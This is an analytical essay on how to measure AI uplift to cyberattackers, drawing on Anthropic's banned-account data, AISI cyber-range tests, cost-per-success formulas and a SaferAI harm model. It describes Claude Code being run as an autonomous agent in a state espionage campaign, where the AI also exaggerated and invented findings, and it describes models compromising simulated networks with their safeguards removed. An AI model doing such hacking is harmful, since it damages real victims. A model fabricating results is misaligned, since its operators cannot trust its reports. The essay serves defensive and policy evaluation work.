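AI developers can see what attackers ask AI to do, which lists of exploited flaws leave out. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts by attack technique the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned from its Claude models for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It concludes that attackers increasingly use AI inside victims' networks as well as to prepare attacks. The evidence for that shift is weaker than the headline figure suggests, but sorting the activity still reveals far more than counting the bans would.

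### How the accounts were sorted

The researchers used ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods that the American non-profit research organisation MITRE runs. MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations". A tactic is a goal at one stage of an attack, such as getting from one computer in a network to others (lateral movement). A technique is a way to achieve that goal, such as logging in through a remote-access service. Many techniques have sub-techniques, such as logging in with one particular protocol.

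The study worked as follows.

1. Anthropic's automated safeguards and its investigators identified accounts that broke its rules on hacking, and the company banned them.
2. The researchers selected 832 of the banned accounts, those with enough detail to show which techniques the user had wanted help with.
3. They produced a summary of each account's activity and extracted the techniques from it. Anything missing from a summary would also be missing from the results.
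4. They matched the techniques to version 18 of ATT&CK. This gave 13,873 observations, which covered 482 different techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics.
5. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

Up to 35 points of the score depend on the attacker's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. Another 35 depend on how much the model could help with the request and on whether the attacker used a chat window or a tool that can automate actions. The last 30 depend on actual or potential impact. The points are added, so someone who has built working malware but has no known victim can still score fairly high. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

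### Mostly preparation

| What the attacker used AI for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 56% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 55% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The total of 832 bans gives an account that writes malware the same weight as one that moves through a hospital's network. The table shows that most attackers wanted help building tools and hiding them. Only 54 accounts used AI for lateral movement, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832. Some of that gap may be built into the score, because an attacker who is already inside a network has more potential impact.

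Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) concludes that attackers are using AI in later and more complex stages of their attacks, that these attacks are becoming more autonomous, and that ATT&CK doesn't fully capture what makes the attackers dangerous.

The best evidence for the second and third conclusions is a single case, a state-sponsored spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. The spies had connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ordinary security-testing tools so the model could run them itself and decide what to probe next. The model exploited a flaw in a public web server, collected passwords and keys, and used them to move through the victim's cloud systems.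 A person directed the final download of the stolen data. The catalogue had entries for the individual steps but none for an AI agent that links them.

Anthropic also found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI now does technical work for people who could not do it themselves. That is plausible, but the study has no comparison group of attackers without AI. Guru and colleagues say that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation. But an attacker who asks a chatbot about 16 techniques may not be able to carry out all of them.

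### From 33% to 56%

The first conclusion rests mainly on the share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher, which rose from 33.5% in the first half of the period to 56.1% in the second. The techniques changed much less.

| Measure | Change between the two halves |
|---|---|
| Accounts scoring medium risk or higher | +67% |
| Finding valid accounts inside a network | +8.9% |
| Automated theft of data | +6.2% |
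| Phishing | −8.6% |
| Developing malware and other capabilities | −12% |

Guru and colleagues call the change in techniques "a subtle directional shift" and report that the concentration of AI use in the early stages remained stable all year. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves. If the halves were equal in size, about 94 more accounts scored medium or higher in the second half than in the first. Only 54 accounts used AI for lateral movement all year, so lateral movement cannot explain the whole rise.

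Nearly all of the accounts above the line were rated medium, the first category above it. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual report on data breaches, includes an analysis of 793 accounts from the first 11 months of the same research, and fewer than 1% of them rated high or critical. The jump to 56% is therefore mostly a move from low to medium. When many accounts score near a boundary, a small change in scores can move many of them across it. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, for example, an average increase of about six points would be enough to produce the jump.

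Several things besides attackers' behaviour could have caused such an increase. Guru and colleagues say better detection may have contributed. According to Verizon, the risk rating is based partly on the number of detection hits, so a more sensitive detector could raise an account's score directly. A more capable model could also raise the score, because it includes how much the model could help with the request. That would be a sign of possible uplift, but because it would come from an assessment of the model, it would not show that attackers had changed what they did.

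The next edition of the study will face the same problem, because Anthropic has used these results to improve its detection of the highest-risk users and will probably find more of them even if their number stays the same. Applying one fixed set of detectors and scoring rules to both periods would make the comparison fairer.

### What one company's records leave out

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* calls AI providers' logs the clearest and most detailed information about how attackers use AI, but notes that they contain nothing about attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines. Attackers can also divide the work among several providers, so each sees only part of the attack. The providers decide what to publish, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people judge its models and safeguards.

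The requirement for enough detail narrows the sample further. A user who spends days building an attack with Claude Code leaves a long record, while an expert who asks two well-chosen questions may leave too little to classify. This could be one reason why 80% of the accounts in the study had misused Claude Code, and it makes that figure a poor guide to attackers in general.

Changes to the catalogue can alter the results too. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) describes how version 19, released in April, split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". An attacker who disguised a file and switched off the antivirus program used one tactic under version 18 but two under version 19. Version 20, released in October, added techniques that involve AI, so part of Anthropic's complaint about the catalogue may be out of date. However, anyone who compares the two years will have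 to reclassify the old cases, or AI-enabled techniques will seem to have first appeared in October, when MITRE added them.

Most importantly, using a technique doesn't mean succeeding with it. In the data Verizon analysed, phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, more than any other method. Yet in Verizon's own incident data, the share of break-ins that began with phishing has barely changed for several years. Verizon suggests that AI may not be raising the success rate against organisations. The comparison isn't exact, because Verizon's incident data covers November 2024 to October 2025 and the account data starts four months later. Phishing could also have increased without changing its share if other kinds of break-in increased just as fast.

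### New families and rare techniques

Sorting attacks by technique makes it possible to give unusual ones more weight. The simplest approach is to count new malware families, but family labels are often unreliable, and even correctly labelled families can differ enormously in importance. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes LONGSTREAM, a program that downloads other malware and disguises its purpose with a lot of harmless code, probably written by AI, including 32 checks of the computer's daylight saving setting. The same report covers PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends a description of the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model and receives instructions on where to tap and swipe. Each adds one to a count of families, although LONGSTREAM uses a new method for the old task of disguising malware, while PROMPTSPY hands over decisions that a human operator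 would normally make.

For each technique in Anthropic's data, Verizon instead counted the malicious programs and hacking tools in ATT&CK that already used it, assuming that a technique with few tools is rare in practice. The median was 55 tools. Fewer than 2.5% of the techniques had one known tool or none, and these included hiding malware in a computer's firmware. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up methods that defenders already know how to detect.

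This result is more informative than a count of techniques, but it measures rarity only within the ATT&CK catalogue. Verizon notes that it cannot identify techniques that ATT&CK does not list. A rare technique is also not necessarily dangerous, since attackers may avoid it because it is difficult or because something easier works just as well.

### The first zero-day exploit developed with AI

A third approach is to look for things that have never happened before. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular web-based tool for managing computer systems, but it worked only for someone who already had a valid username and password. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once.

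Google had high confidence that AI had helped the criminals both find the flaw and write the exploit. The script contained long, textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had made up. Google did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so its evidence came from the exploit rather than from its own logs of user prompts. As with VoidLink, a more careful developer might have left no such signs, so although this was the first known case, there may have been earlier ones.

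Such an event would hardly change Google's yearly totals. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) lists 100 zero-days for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. One more would have raised the 2025 total by about 1%, whereas the total fell by 22 in 2024 and rose by 12 in 2025. The total can also rise because attackers combine more flaws in a single attack. Several phone attacks discovered in 2025 used three or more, and each flaw counts separately.

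The AI-developed exploit, the most novel event in the data, may not belong in the total. Charrier and colleagues count a flaw only if someone maliciously exploited it before a fix was publicly available. Google said its discovery may have prevented the criminals from using the exploit, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' mistakes in implementing it probably interfered as well.

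The case is good evidence that criminals can get useful help from AI with work that usually requires expertise. But criminals motivated by money had already exploited zero-days, including nine in 2025, so having one was not new. Google argues that language models are unusually good at finding this kind of flaw, in which the code runs correctly but contradicts what its developer intended. Conventional scanners tend to miss such flaws. AI therefore probably gave these criminals real uplift, but Google didn't estimate how long they would have needed to find the flaw without it.

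A first event also cannot show a trend. To learn whether more followed quickly, someone would have to count them, and that count would again miss careful attackers.

### A diversity index

Ecologists face a similar problem when one species makes up nearly all the animals in a forest. They sometimes calculate an effective number of species, which is the number of equally common species that would give the same diversity. Applied to malware families, with $p_i$ as the share of samples in family $i$, the formula is:

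$$D = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Suppose a collection has 1,000 samples, of which 990 come from one family and the other ten come from ten different families. The large family has a share of 0.99 and each of the others has 0.001:

$$D = \exp\left(-0.99 \ln 0.99 - 10 \times 0.001 \ln 0.001\right) \approx \exp(0.079) \approx 1.08$$

The collection has 1,000 samples and 11 families, but it is only slightly more diverse than one with a single family. This measure of diversity is an illustration, not an established threat metric, and small changes to the example show why using it as one would be risky.

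| Collection | Samples | Families | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1,000 | 11 | 1.08 |
| The large family doubles | 1,990 | 11 | 1.04 |
| One sample of a new family arrives | 1,001 | 12 | 1.09 |
| The large family disappears | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The index is useful in the second row, where 990 more copies of a familiar program do not make the collection look more threatening. But in the third row it rises by only 0.01, however dangerous the new family is. In the last row it rises ninefold, even though 99% of the samples are gone. A defender could easily be wrong to treat a low value as reassuring or a high one as alarming.

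### Old techniques made cheap

Any measure that rewards novelty could distract from the most damaging attacks. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that AI has so far mainly made existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible. Its examples include the breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, in which one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to refine exploits and scan hundreds of servers, while still directing every stage. The FortiGate break-ins, which relied on weak passwords, would also score close to zero for novelty.

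Suppose AI makes a familiar kind of fraud so cheap that the number of successful attacks rises from 100 to 1,000 a year, and each victim loses $10,000. That adds $9 million in annual losses. A new technique that works once and costs its victim $1 million does far less harm, but a measure weighted toward novelty would rank it higher.

CSIS is right that novelty is a poor guide to total harm, but it is still worth tracking because defenders need to respond differently to familiar and new techniques. They already have ways to detect and block familiar techniques, so they mainly need to apply them faster and more widely. That does little to help organisations that cannot afford good security, and Verizon warns that even simple techniques, once industrialised, could widen the gap between them and everyone else. A genuinely new technique can get past well-defended organisations too, and the first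 example may be the only warning they get before others copy it.

The spying campaign with the score of 100 falls between these categories. Its techniques were already in the catalogue, but combining them now took little human work. Weighting techniques by rarity would not show that change, but measuring the labour and money needed to complete an attack could.

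## What it costs an AI to complete an attack

Breaking into a network takes many steps, and each one requires time, money or skill. One way to measure AI uplift is to track how much AI reduces these requirements. Researchers can estimate part of this by having a model attack a practice network and recording the resources it uses, which can give them evidence before any criminal uses the model.

### Expensive and cheap stages

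Rodriguez and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2025. They took the idea from inflation statistics, which track the price of a basket of typical goods, and used a basket of typical cyberattacks instead. Their method has four stages.

1. Choose representative attacks. The researchers studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of real break-ins, and settled on seven types, including phishing, malware and zero-day attacks.
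2. Split each attack into phases and look for bottlenecks, the phases that have cost attackers most.
3. Test AI models on tasks from those phases. The tests should record how long a model takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs, and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets.
4. Combine the results into a score for how much the model could lower the cost of the attacks.

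To check the bottlenecks, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to price 13 famous attacks, including Stuxnet, the WannaCry ransomware and the SolarWinds spying campaign of 2020. The experts estimated how many days each phase would take a typical Google security expert without AI, and what else the attacker would have to buy. The researchers valued the time at $500,000 a year and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total.

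| Phase | What the attacker does | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | studies the target | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | builds the malware or exploit | 35.9% |
| Delivery | gets it to the target | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | uses it to break in | 9.8% |
| Installation | makes the access last | 3.2% |
| Command and control | directs the malware from outside | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | steals data or causes damage | 17.6% |

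These are rough estimates. The researchers chose the 13 attacks for the exceptional damage they did or could have done, so the shares may not apply to ordinary fraud. One attack can also dominate an average. Including SolarWinds raises the average cost of the last phase from $16,500 to $525,000.

The shares still show why it matters which stage AI makes cheaper. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, divided in roughly these proportions among five stages. Here, "getting in" combines delivery with exploitation, and "keeping access" combines installation with command and control.

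| Stage | Cost without AI | Total cost if AI makes only this stage 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | $19,000 | $82,900 |
| Building the tools | $36,000 | $67,600 |
| Getting in | $18,000 | $83,800 |
| Keeping access | $10,000 | $91,000 |
| Stealing the data | $17,000 | $84,700 |

A tenfold improvement in building tools saves $32,400, but the same improvement in keeping access saves only $9,000. Even if keeping access became free, the attack would still cost $90,000. In general, if a stage makes up a share $c$ of the total and AI makes that stage $k$ times cheaper, the uplift for the whole attack is:

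$$U = \frac{1}{(1 - c) + c/k}$$

However large $k$ becomes, $U$ cannot exceed $1/(1-c)$, which is 1.11 for keeping access and 1.56 for building tools. AI has to help with every stage to make the whole attack ten times cheaper. Packers already give malicious files new hashes at almost no cost, so AI can save very little on that step.

The formula assumes that the attacker could pay for every stage without AI. An amateur may be unable to complete one of the stages at any price they can afford. AI that removes that one obstacle makes the whole attack possible, even if the stage would have been cheap for an expert.

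Rodriguez and colleagues tried their approach on an early version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model solved 11 of 50 security challenges, including one of the 12 hardest. It did best at avoiding detection, with a 40% success rate, but that skill matters mostly for installation and for command and control, which together made up less than 10% of the experts' cost estimates. Its success rate at exploiting flaws was 6%. The results did not include measured costs, and they are now out of date. About a year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on a different set of expert-level tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models.

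### A 32-step break-in

Models that do well on separate tasks may still fail to combine them into a complete attack. To test this, AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and AI companies usually charge by the token.

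| Model | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 | none |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested, April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | not stated | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | not stated | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the later Mythos result. It also reports that this version was the first model to complete a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which it did in three of ten attempts. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) give the figures for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that anyone can download, in *Sovereign by necessity?*. The averages understate how quickly capabilities changed, since Kimi K3 got only one step further than Opus 4.6 on average but still completed the attack once.

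Woodward and Rogoyski also report the best-known price for such an attack. In March 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that a full attempt at a simulated corporate attack cost about £65. The best model completed nearly six times as many steps as the best one 18 months earlier, but no public model had yet finished, and attempts usually failed around the middle. The cost per completed attack, which is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, could not be calculated until a month later, when Mythos Preview completed the attack at least once.

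A low price per attempt can also mislead because an attempt that stops early is no use to an attacker who needs the whole network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run on The Last Ones with the full token budget at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about the same as the NCSC's £65. The cost was an estimated $46 for the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model was about 70 times cheaper than Opus, but it got less far than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released seven months earlier that AISI places below the frontier in hacking ability.

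### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was a weakly defended network with a planned route through it. AISI's newest and hardest network, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planned route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never broke in.

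| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra started a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the $50 figure in its opening paragraph, but the median cost is more than three times as high and a better guide to what an attacker would pay.

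The price of an attempt nearly doubled, from $85 on The Last Ones to $168 here, but the result went from half of an attack on a weak network to a complete attack on a strong one. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from zero to 100%, which would not by itself have increased a count of malware files or phishing sites.

There are good reasons not to apply these prices to real companies. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Zero Energy ran automated protection software, but had no security team, human or AI, to respond to an attack. Its systems lacked recent patches, and one Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and ran entirely on its own premises, whereas most organisations now rely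 on cloud services. However, AISI thinks that better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results.

### Cost per success

An attacker who fails has to pay for another attempt. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the attacker needs $1/p$ attempts on average, so:

$$\text{expected cost per success} = \frac{c}{p}$$

The uplift is the ratio of this cost without AI to the cost with it:

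$$U = \frac{c_{\text{without}} / p_{\text{without}}}{c_{\text{with}} / p_{\text{with}}}$$

If a hypothetical model completes an attack like The Last Ones in 25% of attempts, and each attempt costs $85, its expected cost per success is $340. If a criminal with the necessary skills values an hour at $100, needs 20 hours per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, the expected cost per success is $2,500. The uplift is the ratio of the two costs, about 7.4.

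That understates the cost of using AI, because model fees are only part of it. Someone has to set the model up, choose the target and check the results. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in the spying campaign Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, but it exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so people had to check them. Suppose that the human work takes two hours per attempt, and that either kind of attempt needs $50 of rented servers.

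| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Model fees | $0 | $85 |
| Human time | $2,000 | $200 |
| Servers | $50 | $50 |
| Cost per attempt | $2,050 | $335 |
| Chance of success | 80% | 25% |
| Expected cost per success | $2,563 | $1,340 |

The uplift falls to 1.9. Two hours of human time cost more than twice as much as the model, so making the model free would raise the uplift only to 2.6. Doubling the model's success rate to 50% would raise the uplift to 3.8. Each success also takes eight hours of the criminal's time instead of 25, so one person could carry out about three times as many break-ins in a year. The AI therefore provides throughput uplift even though it fails far more often than the person does.

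The formula depends on $p$, which a handful of test runs can estimate only roughly. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 60%, which makes the cost per success uncertain by a factor of five. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, so its true rate there is probably at least 75% and its cost per success is much less uncertain.

The formula also treats attempts as independent, with the same chance of success each time. A 25% success rate across many companies could mean that the model has a one in four chance at each company, or that it always gets into a quarter of them and never into the rest. An attacker who will take any victim can move on to the next company and pays the same in both cases. But in the second case, an attacker who wants to get into one particular well-defended company may keep paying and never succeed.

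### The price of finding a flaw

Finding a flaw in software is one of the most expensive parts of an advanced attack. The closest recent figures for its cost come from set exercises in AISI's comparison of open and closed models, which tested finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as well as other skills, such as breaking weak cryptography. AISI compared prices on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

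Because the models never failed on these tasks, an attempt costs the same as a success. But the choice of tasks leaves out everything the weaker model found difficult, and the exercises contain known flaws. In real software, a search may find nothing, and a person has to check anything it does find. A researcher who spends $15 on each of 200 searches and finds one real flaw has paid $3,000 for it, not counting wages.

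There is some evidence that real discovery is becoming cheaper too. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, reports that the model found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some of them in widely used software and mobile systems. Irregular also compared the cost of successful runs, assuming the same price per token for both models, and found that GPT-6 Astra's were substantially cheaper. But this comparison excludes the money spent on failed runs, so it does not give the cost per success.

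### Cheaper tokens

The cost of an attack can fall because the AI company cuts its prices, even if the model is no better at hacking. In the example above, a tenfold price cut would raise the uplift from 7.4 to 74 if the cost includes only model fees, but from 1.9 to just 2.5 if it also includes human time and servers. A published uplift figure can therefore depend more on what the researchers included in the cost than on the model.

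A cheaper attack benefits the attacker whatever the cause, so price cuts belong in an estimate of uplift. But they are misleading when someone wants to know whether a new model is more capable than the last one. Using equal token prices, as Irregular does, is one way to separate capability gains from price cuts.

Another approach is to fix the number of tokens. In a set of shorter exercises, AISI gives every model 2.5 million tokens per task and estimates the longest task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Price cuts could not have caused these gains, because the budget is set in tokens.

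A fixed token budget gives different models different amounts of computing, and a tight one makes every model look weaker than it would be when used by a well-funded attacker. AISI says its limit is relatively low and understates what models can do. Without the limit, though, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can no longer calculate the length. Even with it, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time. A developer can also influence the result by choosing the budget, since stopping runs early makes success look rarer and more expensive.

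Attackers do not necessarily pay the advertised price either. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC thinks AI is reducing attackers' costs, largely because free hacking frameworks now work with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell access to commercial models. Someone who uses a stolen account pays nothing for tokens but must still spend time on the attack.

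### Getting caught

In AISI's simulations, a failed attempt costs only the tokens used. On The Last Ones, models were not penalized for setting off security alerts, and nobody was there to respond. A real attacker who fails may alert the victim, who can then fix the weakness, block the attacker's servers or call the police. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in March 2026 the NCSC described current models' attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect.

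The formula can include this risk. If defenders notice a failed attempt with probability $q$, and each time they do so it costs the attacker $L$, then:

$$\text{expected cost per success} = \frac{c}{p} + \frac{1-p}{p} \times q \times L$$

The fraction $(1-p)/p$ is the average number of failures per success. In the example, the AI fails three times for every success, and the person fails once for every four successes. Suppose defenders notice 30% of failures, and each time they do, the attacker has to spend $2,000 on new servers, accounts and tools.

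| | Cost per success | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | $2,713 | |
| AI with a 25% success rate | $3,140 | 0.9 |
| AI with a 90% success rate | $439 | 6.2 |

With a 25% success rate, the AI is now worse than doing the work by hand, although each attempt costs a sixth as much. With a 90% success rate, the risk of getting caught adds only $67. Reliability therefore matters far more against an alert defender than in a simulation without one, and the models' perfect record on Zero Energy may matter more than their price, though that record would probably have been worse with a security team watching.

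If a spy has only one target and the campaign ends as soon as the victim notices a failed attempt, the 25% model would eventually get in 53% of the time, compared with 93% for the person. Lowering the cost of each attempt would not change these rates.

Both results depend on hypothetical values for $q$ and $L$. AISI plans to add active monitoring and real-time response to its simulations, which would help measure how often a model gets caught. How much the attacker loses when that happens is harder to test. A criminal in a country that does not prosecute hacking may lose very little, while a government spy could lose a secret tool that took years to build.

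### The missing half of the ratio

Calculating a ratio also requires the cost without AI, which researchers often have to guess. The 20 hours for The Last Ones is an estimate, and so is the $100 an hour that the example used for the attacker's time. Rodriguez and colleagues assumed $500,000 a year, which is about $250 an hour for a normal working year. At that rate, and ignoring the risk of getting caught, the human attack would cost about $6,300 per success. The uplift would rise only from 1.9 to about 2.5, because the two hours of human help for the AI would also cost more. For someone paid $20 an hour, the uplift would be only about 0.8.

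The best reply is to time people on the same tasks. AISI has done this for more than a third of its shorter exercises and uses experts' estimates for the rest. But only six of those exercises take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human times for them, so the evidence is weakest for the long tasks that most resemble real attacks. Experts also work at different speeds, and security professionals may not be typical of the people who would misuse a model.

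For Zero Energy, AISI carefully measured the cost with AI but, as Zorz notes, did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A controlled trial with skilled people could measure this if it recorded what each group spent and how often it succeeded. Without such a trial, $168 is only the price of an AI attack on one simulated network. The uplift could be large or small, depending on what a person would have charged for the same job.

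The cost measure fits what the NCSC has seen outside the laboratory. In November 2026 it reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, as Martin describes. The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. This is the pattern to expect if AI has mainly made existing attacks cheaper. A fall in cost would matter to any policy threshold worded in terms of cost, but judging the harm also requires estimates of how many more attacks it leads to and what each one does.

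## Modelling the expected harm of AI-assisted attacks

An attack does harm only if someone carries it out, it works and the victim loses something. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that most tests of AI hacking ability do not address these conditions. Risk analysts identify a hazard, then estimate how often it will occur and what the consequences will be. A benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, identifies a hazard, such as a model that can exploit software flaws. It also helps analysts estimate frequency, because attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works reliably, but it gives no information about consequences.

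Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect attackers to adopt AI when it cuts costs, reaches more victims at once, requires less skill or gets past defences. Phishing emails seemed to meet all four conditions, yet in early 2025 they saw little adoption. One explanation they offer is that researchers had tested the wrong skill. They cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers write suspicious emails on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Scammers who do this have little use for fluent prose. The claim about low adoption is now out of date, because Barracuda found that AI wrote half of spam by April 2025. Their main point still holds, because that finding didn't show that victims lost more money.

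### Nine scenarios and four factors

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, by a team led from the organisation SaferAI, tries to put numbers on frequency and consequences. For each type of attack, it estimates the expected damage in a year:

$$E[H] = A \times k \times p \times h$$

As before, $A$ is the number of attackers and $k$ is the number of attempts each one makes. Here $p$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the average damage when it does.

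The team combined types of attacker, target and method into nine scenarios, which range from an amateur redirecting company invoices to a state stealing missile designs. It graded attackers on a five-level scale. The lowest level is amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000, and the highest is the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The team dropped scenarios that were unrealistic, too similar to others, or unlikely to show much benefit from AI. The nine are therefore not a representative sample of cyberattacks, and most should show some uplift.

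The paper works through one scenario in full. Criminal gangs of about ten people use unpatched flaws in internet-facing software to break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, then steal and encrypt their data. The team estimated that, without AI, ten such gangs would each make 200 attempts per year. A successful attack would cost the victim about $815,000, four-fifths of it for recovery.

To estimate the chance of success, the team used the stages in the ATT&CK catalogue. Nine of them could fail: getting in, running malicious code, gaining administrator rights, exploring the network, moving between computers, collecting data, controlling the malware remotely, sending the data out, and encrypting what remains. An attack has to get through all nine, so the team multiplied their probabilities in that order:

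$$0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.70 \times 0.85 \times 0.65 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.80 \approx 0.064$$

No stage has less than an even chance, but only 6.4% of attempts succeed. The expected damage is about $104 million a year:

$$10 \times 200 \times 0.064 \times \$815{,}000 \approx \$104 \text{ million}$$

These inputs are rough. The team estimated the number of gangs by multiplying an assumed 700 ransomware affiliates, who rent their malware from its developers, by a series of estimated shares. This gave 10 gangs, with a plausible range from 1 to 40. Three methods of estimating the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400, and the team settled on 200.

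### From benchmark scores to damage

The team then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had AI. It measured AI ability with two benchmarks. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The best scores the team used in its October 2025 simulations were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench.

Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the value of each factor in the ransomware scenario if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They then discussed and revised their estimates, a procedure known as a Delphi study. Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the team also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five kinds of security specialist and make these estimates.

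Every estimate came with a range. A program picked one estimator at random, drew a value for each factor from that estimator's ranges, and multiplied the values. It repeated this 100,000 times for the ransomware scenario. This method, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible results instead of a single figure.

### How much AI raises the chance of success

The paper defines efficacy uplift as follows:

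$$\text{efficacy uplift} = \frac{\text{expected probability of success with AI}}{\text{expected probability of success without AI}}$$

The table below gives a rough version for the ransomware scenario, using the most likely values from the simulated experts. It changes the probabilities of only five stages, because the team did not ask for new estimates of stages that already had at least an 85% chance of success.

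| Factor | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 1.20 |
| Attempts per gang in a year | 200 | 215 | 1.08 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 10.4% | 1.63 |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | 1.12 |
| Expected damage in a year | $104 million | $246 million | 2.4 |

Efficacy uplift is about 1.6 here and volume uplift about 1.3. The paper's ratios differ because they use averages over all the simulated results. For an AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks, the same simple calculation gives about five times as much damage as there would be without AI. Given how far models have advanced since October 2025, that figure may be the better guide to damage at the end of 2026.

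The uncertainty in these estimates is far larger than the estimated uplift. With late-2025 AI, 90% of the simulated annual damage results fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion, a 200-fold range. The chance of success ranged from 0.4% to 15%, a range that includes the 6.4% estimated without AI. The human experts also expected much larger increases in damage than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

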